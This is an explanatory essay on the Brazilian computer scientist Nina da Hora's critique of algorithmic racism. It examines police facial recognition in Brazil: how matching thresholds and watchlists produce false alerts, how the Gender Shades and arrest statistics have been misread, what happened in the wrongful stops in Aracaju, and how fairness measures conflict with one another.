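# Nina da Hora on algorithmic bias and facial recognition in Brazil

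## Nina da Hora's work and how police facial recognition operates in Brazil

Nina da Hora (Ana Carolina Silva das Neves da Hora) is a Brazilian computer scientist who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence and racial bias in facial recognition. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. Da Hora founded the Instituto da Hora, a digital rights organisation, and publicly criticises how Brazilian police use this software. Her main ideas appear in her 2021 undergraduate thesis on algorithmic racism and in a 2025 essay on what she calls computational epistemicide, the way computing shuts out the knowledge and experience of Black and other marginalised people.

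*Ética em IA* (2021) is the thesis that completed Da Hora's computer science degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). She says early in it that her approach is ethical rather than technical, and that she expects to open a debate more than to deliver objective results. Her master's research at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) is more concerned with measurement. She is studying how variation in facial geometry affects recognition algorithms across ethnic groups, with the computer scientist Sandra Avila as supervisor and Marisol Marini as co-supervisor. Unicamp's *Recent Publications*, a page on Avila's research and students, still listed her as a master's student in March 2026, so she had probably not defended her dissertation by then. Her funding comes from CNPq, Brazil's federal research council, and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

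Much of her work is for people outside universities. She has published a book in Portuguese that explains algorithms to general readers, and she co-wrote a chapter on reducing bias in machine learning with researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech, according to the A+ Alliance's *Nina da Hora*, a first-person profile in its global directory. In 2016 she coordinated a PyLadies project that taught women to program, according to the Museu do Amanhã's *Ana Carolina da Hora*, a biography from the Rio science museum. She later started a YouTube channel on computational thinking, Computação da Hora, and a podcast, Ogunhê, on African scientists and Black contributions to science. She has also written columns for *MIT Technology Review* and *Gizmodo*. B9's podcast page *Diversidade e Tecnologia* mentions her digital literacy projects for young people from state schools and the urban peripheries.

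She sat on the Transparency Commission of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, where she assessed the security and openness of the electoral process, and she has done research at the Getúlio Vargas Foundation's Center for Technology and Society. She told the A+ Alliance that she also advises the Brazilian Presidency on technology as a volunteer, holds a Ford Foundation global fellowship and contributes to a council on responsible AI at Chatham House, the London policy institute. She discusses content policy, safety strategy and product launches as a member of TikTok's safety council in Brazil, according to *Nina Da Hora*, a profile from Stanford's centre for the study of race and ethnicity (CCSRE).

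Some of these ties are to the kind of company she criticises. She says she wants to reduce the harm that large Silicon Valley firms do, but she has a DeepMind scholarship and a seat on a TikTok council. Neither tie counts against an argument about police cameras, but both are worth disclosing.

Profiles of da Hora often call her an "anti-racist hacker", a phrase the Museu do Amanhã connects with making "decolonial technologies". Her thesis helps explain the word "decolonial". In it, she argues that digital tools reproduce the logic of colonisation through their algorithms, whether or not anyone intends it. On this reading, "hacking" means learning how a system works as an engineer would and contesting it as a campaigner, and has little to do with breaking into computers. In her own profile, she describes combining fairness research, ethics, machine learning and activism to change how people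 build AI.

Da Hora's organisation, the Instituto da Hora, promotes digital rights together with Black and indigenous communities and runs a project page on facial recognition called *Reconhecimento Artificial* ("Artificial Recognition"). Da Hora also worked with Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation, on *Eyes on the Watchers*, a report on police facial recognition. Because the report is a joint work, its positions are not necessarily hers. She gives her own views in *Surveillance Algorithms*, a magazine feature from late 2025, where she says the technology is riskier in Brazil because regulation is weak, the country has a long history of racial inequality, and police forces do not disclose how they use it. She adds that police have already used it on protests, football supporters' groups and street Carnival parades, and that this discourages people from demonstrating.

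### From a camera image to an alert

The technical introduction to the thesis, for which da Hora draws on the 2005 *Handbook of Face Recognition*, divides the process into four steps.

In the first step, detection, the software separates the face from the background and locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and outline. In video, it may also have to follow the face from frame to frame.

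The software then normalises the images, because cameras capture faces at different angles and in different light. It crops and warps each face into a standard frame (geometric normalisation) and evens out properties such as brightness and grey scale (photometric normalisation).

In the third step, feature extraction, the software computes a set of numbers from the image, typically a few hundred, which should differ between two people but stay nearly the same for one person across poses and lighting. Early systems relied on hand-written rules about what a face looks like. Da Hora objects that this translation into formulas limited the analysis to one way of seeing a face, although people recognise faces in many ways. Current systems mostly use convolutional neural networks, which learn their features from example images. The network passes small filters over the picture. Its early layers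 respond to simple features like edges, colours and patches, and its last layers respond to features specific to the task. Developers usually take an existing network, replace the final layers and retrain it on their own images instead of training one from scratch. This saves time and money, and it means the new system keeps most of what the old one had learned.

In the last step, matching, the software compares the numbers from the camera face with those from one or more stored faces and computes a similarity score for each pair. The system reports a match between a camera face x and a stored face y when their score, s(x, y), is at least t, the match threshold.

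If an operator raises the threshold t, the system produces fewer false matches (alerts that name the wrong person) but misses more of the people it should find, because a blurred image of the right person can score below t. Lowering t does the reverse. No setting removes both errors as long as some pairs of photographs of different people score higher than some pairs of the same person. The thesis at one point mistakenly treats the threshold as a synonym for accuracy. Someone chooses the threshold, and accuracy depends on that choice and on the particular faces, cameras and light.

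### Unlocking a phone and searching a crowd

The same four steps serve two purposes. One-to-one verification checks whether a face belongs to the claimed person, as when someone unlocks a phone, and returns yes or no. One-to-many identification searches for a face in a database of many people and returns a name or "unknown". Police street cameras use identification to compare each passer-by with a watchlist, the database of wanted people. Da Hora notes that in this setting the software returns every face that clears the threshold, not just the most similar one.

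In her thesis, she also distinguishes recognising a cooperative person at close range from recognising an uncooperative one at a distance, which she calls harder. A person unlocking a phone is less than a metre away, faces the lens and wants the system to work. A person crossing a square is far from the camera, may be looking elsewhere and does not know that a search is taking place.

The chance of a false alert also grows with the size of the watchlist. If a comparison between two strangers produces a false match with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a search through N stored faces produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. A false match rate of one in a million would be excellent for a phone, but with a watchlist of 100,000 people it would trigger alerts for nearly one in ten passers-by who are not on it. An operator would have to raise the match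 threshold a long way to make the system usable. Even with f at one in a billion, one passer-by in 10,000 would trigger a false alert, or about ten a day at a station that 100,000 people cross daily. These figures are invented, and real comparisons are not fully independent (relatives look alike, for example), but they show why an error rate from phone unlocking cannot be applied directly to street surveillance.

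Daniel Edler Duarte, who studies policing technology at the University of São Paulo's Center for the Study of Violence, similarly says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that even the 95 percent accuracy supporters advertise would produce thousands of errors. He is right about the scale, although the 95 percent figure doesn't specify which of the two errors it measures or at what threshold.

In Brazil the watchlist comes from the National Justice Council's database of people with outstanding arrest warrants. The same feature describes that database as the algorithm's training data, which confuses the watchlist with the training images. Developers use the training images in the third step, and these determine how well the software tells faces apart. The watchlist enters only at the fourth step and determines whom the police are looking for. Both can introduce a racial skew, but in different ways.

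Photographic identification (*reconhecimento fotográfico*) is a separate practice from facial recognition, although the names are easily confused. A witness picks a suspect from photographs, and the police need no face-matching software. There is no score or threshold, and mistakes come from the witness's memory and from the police's choice of photographs. A wrongful arrest that began with a police photo album is therefore not evidence about facial recognition software, even if the two practices harm the same people. Da Hora's thesis discusses photographic identification in its own section, titled "echoes of the past", as a forerunner of automated recognition.

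An alert from a street camera means only that a similarity score has passed a threshold, and officers decide what to do next. In November 2023 military police in Aracaju, the capital of the north-eastern state of Sergipe, surrounded Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, at the Pré-Caju festival. By her account they took her phone, smashed her glass and put her in a police car. She had left her identity card at home, and when her parents brought it to the station, a quick check showed that the system had confused her with a wanted person. Five months later, in the same city, police took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer who is also Black, out of the stands during the state football final and searched him roughly. They told him the reason only after they had checked his documents, according to Rodrigues (2025), a reporter for the public news agency Agência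 Brasil. Bastos described the episode on social media, and the state government suspended police use of the system. In both cases the officers treated the alert as an identification before they checked the person's documents, which quickly showed the mistake.

### How many systems, and at what cost

Brazilian authorities began adopting facial recognition around the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. The larger push came in 2019, when the Ministry of Justice's Ordinance 793 made federal public security funds available for camera systems with facial recognition. That year, Rio de Janeiro's military police started a pilot in Copacabana. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Tarcizio Silva, Exposing Algorithmic Racism* describes Bahia, in the north-east, as one of the first states to put such systems in public spaces.

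The fullest national count, published in 2025, comes from the Federal Public Defenders' Office (DPU) and the Center for Studies on Public Security and Citizenship (CESeC), a research centre in Rio, which surveyed the states between July and December 2024. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (CESeC/DPU, 2025), a set of slides presenting the results, reports 337 active projects and 81 million people under potential surveillance. Rodrigues, who covered the report's release in May 2025, gives 376 projects as of April and almost 83 million people, about 40 percent of the population. A later cut-off date may explain the higher figures. Both population figures count people the projects could reach, not faces that cameras have scanned.

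The number of projects is a crude measure because a project can be almost any size. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reported an earlier count in which Goiás led with 45 projects, Amazonas had 21, and São Paulo, by far the most populous state, had 12. Pablo Nunes of CESeC said the distribution followed neither crime statistics nor population. But one of São Paulo's projects was the state capital's Smart Sampa, whose contract provided for 20,000 cameras by the end of 2024.

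The survey found at least R$160 million in public investment in facial recognition, based on answers from 23 of the 27 federal units. Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe, the state where police stopped Santos and Bastos, did not reply. Individual contracts suggest that the true total is much higher. Smart Sampa alone costs R$9.8 million a month, or nearly R$118 million a year.

*Surveillance Algorithms* reports that Bahia's security secretariat has a contract worth US$126.35 million for the period to July 2026. Even at five reais to the dollar, that is more than R$630 million, about four times the survey's minimum for the whole country. Part of the gap may be due to definitions, since facial recognition is only one component of the Bahia contract. The contract covers cameras, at an average of US$12,600 per point, and infrastructure in 78 of the state's 417 municipalities. It is unclear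 whether Bahia has renewed the contract since it was due to end.

The benefit to the public is hard to establish, mainly because police forces publish so little. CESeC has documented 24 failures of these systems between 2019 and April 2025, but those are only the cases that became known. Rodrigues also quotes the DPU and CESeC report as finding that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a misidentification. That rate would be damning, but without the number of stops it is based on, it is unclear whether it applies to Brazilian policing in general or only to a small set of known cases.

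Bahia's government considers its programme a success, but Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, CESeC's project for monitoring police technology, says that crime has not improved there and that killings by police have risen. Her figures do not show what would have happened without the cameras, and the state has not shown that either. In a separate study, CESeC and the research group Lapin compared the few states that supplied data on arrests. Bahia had made the most arrests with the technology, more than half of them for minor crimes.

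Brazilian police use facial recognition without a national law specific to it. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Open Letter to Ban the Use of Digital Facial Recognition Technologies* calls for police to stop using it altogether.

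## Algorithmic racism: how racial bias enters facial recognition

Da Hora's 2021 thesis takes its main term, algorithmic racism, from the Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva. His definition, as da Hora quotes it, covers the ways digital technologies and automation drive racial discrimination, whether structural, economic, political or emotional. He adds that these technologies grew out of a white supremacist ideology in the West and make the discrimination harder to identify. Algorithmic bias is a narrower term for a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges groups of people. A laboratory can measure it with a set of labelled photographs. Judging whether a police force's cameras are a case of algorithmic racism also requires looking at who is on the watchlist, where the cameras are and what officers do after an alert.

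### The argument of the thesis

Da Hora argues that science and technology are less neutral than their reputation suggests, because their developers do not represent the whole population and colonisation left industrial power with a few people. A neural network extracts patterns from examples, so it will reproduce any prejudice they carry. This prejudice is hard to find because the network's programmers often cannot tell which patterns it used. As evidence of harm, da Hora cites software that fails on Black faces and arrests that fall overwhelmingly on Black people. She treats facial recognition as an example of algorithmic racism rather than as her central question. She concludes that algorithmic racism is a structural problem and not a computational one, although computer scientists need to discuss it too.

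The parts of the argument about developers and data are plausible but hard to test. The evidence of harm comes mainly from two easily checked numbers.

Da Hora distinguishes learned prejudice, cognitive bias and statistical bias. Learned prejudice means judging someone by an irrelevant characteristic, usually because of a belief about their group, and often without saying so. Her example of cognitive bias is confirmation bias, which means reading new information as support for what one already believes. An officer would show this bias by treating an alert as proof and a suspect's denials as lies. Statistical bias is a systematic error in the data. Da Hora rightly notes that a dataset can be unbiased only for one particular problem, so reusing it for another may introduce a new bias. Developers of facial recognition routinely reuse data in this way when they retrain an existing network.

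The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More varied training photographs could reduce statistical bias but would do nothing about an officer's prejudice. The thesis doesn't identify which kind of bias causes which failure, and says only that historical racial bias is more than an error in a dataset or a model.

Da Hora devotes much of the thesis to history to show that the problem is older than computers. She draws on *Dark Matters* (2015), in which Simone Browne of the University of Texas at Austin argues that surveillance was essential to transatlantic slavery because slaveholders had to track millions of captive people as property. Traders branded captives, and in the United States skin colour itself became evidence of legal status, so people who escaped by passing as white evaded an early form of biometric profiling. Da Hora sees facial recognition as a continuation of this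 logic. She also notes that abolitionists monitored slave catchers and handed out leaflets warning of them, much as people now film the police on their phones. Her examples are mostly American, but slaveholders in Brazil also branded runaways, using an F for *fugido*.

She then turns to Francis Galton, the British statistician who coined the word "eugenics". Galton superimposed photographs of convicted men, hoping to find the essential criminal face, but found none. Da Hora compares this with a 2016 paper in which Chinese researchers claimed to tell criminals from other people by the curve of the lips, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes and an angle between nose and mouth. Other academics criticised it heavily. The paper closely parallels Galton's work, but the comparison with police cameras is much looser, because matching software checks whether a face resembles one on the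 watchlist, not whether it looks criminal.

Kodak's Shirley cards were reference portraits of white women that photographic laboratories used to calibrate colour and skin tone. By da Hora's account, they were still the international standard in the 1990s. A process tuned to light skin can lose detail in dark skin, and software cannot extract features that the image lacks. Da Hora argues that the problem continued with digital cameras, but she gives no measurements of them, so its effect on present systems is a hypothesis.

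### Errors on Black faces

In *Surveillance Algorithms*, da Hora says that facial recognition "has a higher error rate for Black faces" and so makes an already violent situation worse. Her thesis claims more specifically that Microsoft's software made errors in identifying 93.6 percent of Black faces. She cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but the study does not support this claim.

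Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 faces. The products had to label each face male or female, a task called gender classification. This task does not involve comparing the face with anyone else's, so it cannot produce a false match. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 percent, according to the results page of MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft made no errors and IBM erred 0.3 percent of the time. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, with an error rate of 0.7 percent, so skin colour alone does not explain the errors.

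Many accounts contrast the 34.7 percent error rate with one of 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Each figure is the worst result for its group, and the two come from different products. The widest gap within one product was similar, at 34.4 percentage points. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, confuses the two tasks as da Hora does, describing both figures as failures to *identify* people.

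Darker-skinned faces accounted for 93.6 percent of the errors Microsoft's software made in classifying gender. *Facial recognition AIs have a hard time with dark skin*, a blog post about the project, also uses the figure this way. No group in the study had an error rate near that high. For example, if software mislabeled 60 of 500 darker faces and four of 500 lighter ones, darker faces would account for 94 percent of the errors, but the software would have mislabeled only 12 percent of the darker faces.

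The thesis contains a similar slip about photographic identification. Da Hora writes that 83 percent of people wrongly imprisoned in Brazil were imprisoned because of it, but according to the title of the news report she cites, 83 percent of the people wrongly imprisoned through photographic identification are Black.

Her opening example concerns yet another task, detection, which is the first step in the process. As a graduate student, Buolamwini found that software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask, as she recounts for MIT Media Lab. On a street camera, this failure would cause the system to miss a wanted person rather than flag an innocent one.

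The thesis gives only individual cases of false matches. A young man in China unlocked his mother's iPhone X with his own face, and a woman there unlocked a colleague's. Da Hora also mentions Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police arrested after a false match, but she places him among protesters detained after the Black Lives Matter demonstrations of 2020. Police actually arrested him that January, months before those protests, over a theft from a watch shop.

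*Considerations on the Right to Non-Discrimination and the Use of Facial Recognition*, Lemos's conference paper on Brazilian policing, describes better evidence, a 2011 study in which P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested face matching. They compared eight Western and five East Asian algorithms from a 2006 vendor test. On average, the Western algorithms did better on white faces and the East Asian ones on Asian faces. In a second experiment, with 40 pairs of faces from each group, both sets of algorithms performed about equally well on white faces. On East Asian faces, the East Asian algorithms scored 0.75 out of 1 and the Western ones between 0.5 and 0.55. The software is long obsolete and the comparisons did not include Black faces, but the results suggest that where developers work, and presumably whose photographs they use, affects which faces the software can tell apart.

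The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of this software, published a much larger study of demographic differences in 2019. In one-to-one verification, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many identification, which police street cameras use, false matches were more common for African American women. Some algorithms showed little difference between groups, and those with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate.

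NIST's results support what da Hora said in the interview, at least as a general tendency in 2019, and are much better evidence for it than *Gender Shades*. But they fit poorly with the thesis's conclusion that the problem is not computational. If it were not computational at all, algorithms from the same unequal societies should fail in much the same way. Some did far better than others, so engineering choices matter too.

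The size of the gap in Brazil depends on the product, its version and the match threshold. Rio's military police use FindFace, from the Russian company NTech Lab, according to a 2024 investigation by Agência Pública that Brasil de Fato carried. Raquel Saraiva, who heads IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, argues that imported software is likely to perform worse in Brazil because its developers trained it on a different population. Her argument is consistent with the 2011 study, but only testing the software on Brazilian faces could show whether she is right.

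A vendor's overall accuracy figure cannot replace such a test. Lemos points out that Labeled Faces in the Wild, once the standard test set, was 83.5 percent white and 77.5 percent male. If a program made errors on 1 percent of the white faces in such a set and 10 percent of the others, its overall error rate would be only about 2.5 percent.

### Who gets arrested

The main Brazilian figure da Hora cites is that 90.5 percent of people arrested through facial recognition are Black. It comes from work by Pablo Nunes of CESeC, who counted 151 such arrests between March and October 2019. Lemos reports that race was available for only 42 of them. The percentage is therefore based on 38 Black people and four white people.

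According to Brasil de Fato, the arrests took place in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. The article wrongly applies the percentage to all 151. Another Brasil de Fato article, about a plan for cameras in Recife, gives a total of 191 people and adds a fifth state, Ceará. *Surveillance Algorithms* applies the percentage to the whole country and states it in the present tense.

The Black share of the 151 people could be anywhere from 25 percent, if the other 109 were all white, to 97 percent, if they were all Black. Neither extreme is likely, but the 42 whose race is known were not a random sample, and reports may have recorded race more often in some places or kinds of case than in others.

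The share also needs a baseline. Lemos uses the national population, which was 50.7 percent Black in the 2010 census, and finds the arrests disproportionate enough to raise "a red flag". But in the 2022 census, about four in five people in Bahia were Black, compared with fewer than one in four in Santa Catarina. A random group of 42 people from Bahia would include about 34 Black people, not far from 38, while a group with 38 would be very unlikely in Santa Catarina. Without the number of recorded cases from each state, a comparison with the general population proves little.

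The watchlist is a better comparison, because the cameras are supposed to find the people on it. The nearest substitute for its racial make-up is that of the prison population, which was 66.3 percent Black according to the 2021 public security yearbook cited by Brasil de Fato. At that rate, about 28 of the 42 would have been Black, rather than 38. Chance would not easily explain that gap in a random sample, but the 42 were not a random sample, and people with outstanding warrants in four states may differ from prisoners nationwide.

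A racial skew of this size also occurs when people are identified from photographs without software. Public defenders documented 90 wrongful arrests in ten states that resulted from photographic identification. Of the 79 cases with race on record, 81 percent involved Black people. Da Hora cites a similar analysis by the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, in which 60 percent of innocent people in prison were Black, as were 71 percent of those imprisoned because of a mistaken identification.

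Black people made up 90.5 percent of these early arrests where race is known. This figure cannot show that facial recognition misidentifies Black people more often, because it would be the same if all 38 Black people had outstanding warrants and the software had identified each of them correctly. Lemos says the data cannot show discriminatory use either. Still, the high share of Black people among those arrested is a reason to examine the software, the warrants and the places where police put cameras. Lemos notes that if a force chooses places by past arrest numbers, it will tend to choose poor neighbourhoods that it already polices heavily.

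The watchlist alone can also produce unequal errors. Thallita Lima of CESeC's O Panóptico project says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that a database with many people of colour will lead the system to recognise more people of colour. Suppose, to simplify, that the software is equally accurate for everyone and confuses strangers only with others of the same racial group. If two-thirds of the faces on the watchlist are Black, a Black passer-by has about twice as many chances of a false match as a white one. This is perhaps the best support for da Hora's structural argument, because the unfairness comes from whom the courts and police pursue and would remain even if the training photographs were perfectly balanced.

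### Wrong alerts and wrongful stops

Even low error rates produce mostly wrong alerts when few of the people passing a camera are wanted. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan one million faces, 200 of them belonging to wanted people, and the system detects 90 percent of those. It also checks every other face against the whole watchlist and wrongly matches one in 1,000. Police receive 180 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones, so roughly 85 percent of the alerts name the wrong person. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 99.9 percent accuracy, because the system handled nearly all the faces correctly.

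Suppose half of the people passing are Black and their false match rate is three times everyone else's, with the average rate unchanged. About 750 of the 1,000 wrong alerts would then be for Black people.

Gildeane Santos, whom police wrongly held at the Pré-Caju festival in Aracaju in November 2023, faced such an alert twice in one night. The newspaper *Hora do Povo* reported her story on 15 November in an article republished as Data Privacy Brasil's *Confused with a Criminal by ‘Artificial Intelligence,’ Woman Denounces Racism*. The article calls her Thaís Santos, a 31-year-old administrative assistant. Some details differ from later accounts, but it is almost certainly the same case. Half an hour after she arrived, three plainclothes officers told her that a camera had flagged her as a possible fugitive. They established that she was not the wanted woman, showed her the photograph ("She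 didn't look like me," Santos said) and let her go.

Two hours later, four military police officers stopped her again, this time violently, and made her put her hands behind her back to be handcuffed in front of the crowd. She was so frightened that she urinated on herself during both stops. She told reporters that she had suffered discrimination "for being poor and Black".

Sergipe's security secretariat replied that the system had found a "high similarity" with a woman who had an outstanding warrant, and that officers must check alerts thoroughly because the technology is not 100 percent accurate. Officers had already checked this alert, but their finding did not protect the woman the system had flagged, and it would not have changed the similarity score. The system will keep matching her face to the same photograph until someone removes the photograph or changes the threshold, and other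 patrols may act on the match unless someone warns them.

In May 2026 a Sergipe court ordered the state and the municipality of Aracaju to pay R$120,000 to a woman whom police had wrongly stopped at the same festival, according to a news database entry, GDELT Cloud's *Brazil court orders state and police to pay compensation for wrongful stop* (2026). The entry does not name her, but she is probably Santos, because it mentions a second police approach, which the court called degrading and disproportionate. Governor Fábio Mitidieri had already suspended the technology over the errors with Santos and Bastos, the man taken from the football final, according to Demarest's *Ainda sem regulacao estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024).

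Some reported cases are less clear. On 17 April 2024 three military police officers stopped Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant, at a dental clinic in Rio's Bonsucesso district. He told Agência Pública, whose investigation Brasil de Fato published, that they held a gun to his back and put him in a patrol car. He said they eventually accepted that he was not the man in their photograph and told him a camera across from the station had identified him. The military police later said they had no record of a facial recognition alert in Bonsucesso that day. Either their records are incomplete or the officers gave Silva a false explanation, and outsiders cannot tell which.

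Rio's military police say they check alerts in three stages: staff review the video, officers approach the person, and a police station confirms the identity and the warrant. For someone like Silva, the last check comes after the armed stop. The human rights commission of Rio's state legislature has also helped a Black psychologist whom the system wrongly identified as a criminal. On New Year's Eve, police detained a woman because the warrant database was out of date, and soon released her. In her case, the software may well have matched the face correctly.

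## Why a more accurate system could still be unjust

More accurate software might have spared Gildeane Santos both stops at the Pré-Caju festival, but it cannot correct an out-of-date warrant. Da Hora argues more generally that accuracy is the wrong goal. She makes the case in *Contra a métrica do mundo* ("Against the metric of the world"), an essay in a 2025 special issue on AI from Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil. Most of her examples there are models that predict behavior, such as whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. In 2026 she extended the argument to images in general and then to facial recognition.

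### Computational epistemicide

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos used "epistemicide" to mean the destruction of dominated peoples' knowledge, which he thought had reached much further than genocide. In her 2005 doctoral thesis, *A Construção do Outro como Não-Ser como fundamento do Ser*, the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro widened his term to include a continuing process that denies Black people good schooling, damages their self-esteem and treats them as less intelligent. She argues that dismissing a people's knowledge also means dismissing their capacity to know.

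Da Hora carries the idea over to software. Her most compact definition comes from da Hora (2026), in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga*, an essay on computer vision. Computational epistemicide, she writes there, is the process by which technical choices about datasets, model designs, metrics and thresholds join a long history of destroying and ranking knowledge, memories and ways of life, above all those of Black, Indigenous and peripheral populations. (In her author note she already has a master's degree in AI from Unicamp, so she may have defended her dissertation earlier than the university's page suggests.)

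In the 2025 essay, she divides the process into four layers. They are easiest to follow in one of her recurring examples, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets credit.

In the first stage, data collection, someone has to decide what to record and in which categories. If the bank records formal loans but not the informal lending that many poor families rely on, the model's data will not include those families' history of repaying each other. Modelling then turns each applicant into a vector, a list of numbers. Da Hora calls this conversion an act of epistemic violence, objecting that it treats schooling, postcode and credit history as relevant but not solidarity networks.

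The metrics layer defines what counts as a mistake. A bank sees when a borrower defaults, but it never finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid, so it can easily count only one of the two errors. The last layer, governance, concerns who stores the data, who can access it and who profits from it.

The four layers are a useful checklist, and most engineers would accept that people make choices at each of them. The claim of violence is harder to accept as it stands. Every record, including a doctor's notes, leaves things out, and the omission does harm only if it leads to a worse decision or takes away the person's chance to object. Da Hora's use of the concept also lacks one part of Carneiro's. Carneiro describes schools that damage a child's capacity to learn, whereas a credit model leaves out what applicants know about their own lives but doesn't make them less able to know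 it.

### How a police record becomes a prediction

Da Hora states the mathematics of machine learning in one line. A developer has recorded examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), a set H of possible models and a loss function L, which sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. Training searches H for the model h that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Each x describes a case, and each y is its label, the outcome on record. The formula includes no check on whether the label is true.

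That gap matters a great deal with police data because, as da Hora points out, crime records depend on where commanders send patrols, whom officers stop, and whom they arrest rather than warn. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year. Police patrol one heavily and record 500 of its offences, but they record only 200 in the other. Da Hora's five steps from prejudice to mathematical fact would then be as follows.

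- Extraction: uneven patrolling leaves a pattern in the data, 500 offences against 200.
- Abstraction: the pattern becomes a statistical correlation between district and crime.
- Optimisation: the model uses the correlation because doing so lowers its error.
- Naturalisation: the police present the forecast as an objective discovery that one district has two and a half times as much crime.
- Legitimation: commanders cite the forecast when they send more patrols there.

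If patrols don't change, next year's records will again be 500 and 200, and the model's forecast will match them perfectly. The forecast will still be wrong about crime, which is equal in the two districts. If commanders move patrols to follow the forecast, the recorded gap will widen and seem to confirm it. This is what da Hora means when she writes that the trouble with such algorithms is that they are right too often, not that they make errors.

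Da Hora overstates the point when she turns to reoffending. She writes that a model that is 95 percent accurate reproduces the historical patterns of selective policing with 95 percent fidelity. Accuracy measures how often the model agrees with the labels, but the labels reflect both what people did and what police noticed, in proportions that vary by offence. Her argument is strong for drug possession, where arrests depend heavily on whom police search, and much weaker for murder, because police learn of most killings whoever the victim is.

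### Equal error rates on the street

The 2025 essay does not address a difference between face matching and crime prediction. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, regardless of police habits, so a developer can test the matching against accurate labels. Selective policing instead affects the system through the watchlist and the choice of camera locations.

An invented example shows how much the second of these can matter. Police cameras scan 800,000 faces in districts where most people are Black and 200,000 in the rest of the city. The software wrongly flags one face in 1,000, whatever the person's race, so it produces 800 wrong alerts in the mostly Black districts and 200 elsewhere. Laboratory tests would show no algorithmic bias, but if the two areas have equal populations, people in the mostly Black districts face four times the risk of a wrongful stop.

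Suppose the vendor improves the software tenfold. Wrong alerts fall to 80 and 20. The ratio is unchanged, but 900 fewer people have to explain themselves to armed officers, a large gain that an argument against accuracy should not dismiss. Da Hora responds with a political argument that institutions gain a justification for using a system more widely when they can call it more accurate. If the police respond to the better software by scanning ten times as many faces, the city is back to 1,000 wrong alerts. She offers no data on whether police forces actually behave this way.

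### The face as a list of numbers

In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a paper for a leading conference on fairness in computing, da Hora (2026) argues that facial recognition would do harm even if it performed equally well for every group, because the method itself is harmful. She compares it with Victor Frankenstein's method, because the software takes a living face apart and assembles a substitute, which institutions then treat as the person.

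Da Hora describes how a typical modern system reduces a street scene of about two million pixel values to a standardised face of 12,544 pixels, and then to 512 numbers called an embedding. She puts the compression from the standardised face to the embedding at about 4,000 to one, but 12,544 divided by 512 is only about 25. The larger figure fits the compression from the whole scene to the embedding, and most of that scene is not the face.

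Da Hora's objection does not depend on how accurate the system is. Cropping an image to the face removes the person's body, gestures and companions. Landmarking records fixed positions on a face that changes with mood, illness and age. The threshold then replaces the open question of whether this is the same person with a test of whether two points representing the faces are close enough. She concedes that people still recognise each other in ordinary ways, but their recognition carries less weight than the score. When Robert Williams told Detroit police that he was not the man in their image, an officer answered, "The computer says it's you."

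Da Hora answers several objections. One is that surveillance makes Black people too visible, which seems the opposite of erasing them. She replies that the system makes them visible only as data and gives them no say in how institutions know them. Another is that a thermometer also reduces the world to a number. She agrees that measurement is not violence in itself, but argues that face matching differs because its standard face comes from a history in which people's appearance had already been ranked by how normal it was considered, and because the person measured cannot contest the result. A third objection is that the technology finds missing children. She responds that police use rare successes to justify a permanent system that scans everyone.

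The reply about children shifts the question from how much good the system does to who controls it. That is a fair question, but a parent could reasonably want both answered. The reply about thermometers is better, but it makes the injustice depend on history and the lack of any way to appeal, rather than on the numbers alone.

Her own evidence also supports this. She lists the public defenders' 81 percent figure, which concerns photographic identification, among the consequences of turning faces into data. (She also says the cases were all in Rio.) If a similar injustice occurs without the software, it must come at least partly from whom police suspect and how readily they act on a resemblance.

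### Fairness measures that conflict

Many computer scientists would respond to these problems by building a fairness requirement into the model. In the 2025 essay, da Hora objects that the technical definitions of fairness are often incompatible, and mathematical results support her on this point.

A hypothetical tool screens two groups of 1,000 people each and flags those it rates as likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 percent will reoffend, and in group B, 20 percent will. The tool seems even-handed because, in both groups, 80 percent of the people it flags will reoffend and it misses 20 percent of those who will.

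| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a wrong flag as a similar person in group B. The gap follows from the other figures. If p is the share of true cases in a group, v the share of flags that are right and m the share of true cases missed, then

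false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If the share of flags that are correct (v) and the share of cases missed (m) are the same in both groups, the false positive rate can be equal only if the share of people who are actual cases (p) is also equal. A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent while still missing 20 percent of cases, but then 94 percent of its flags would be correct, against 80 percent in group B, so a flag would be stronger evidence about someone in group A than about someone in group B.

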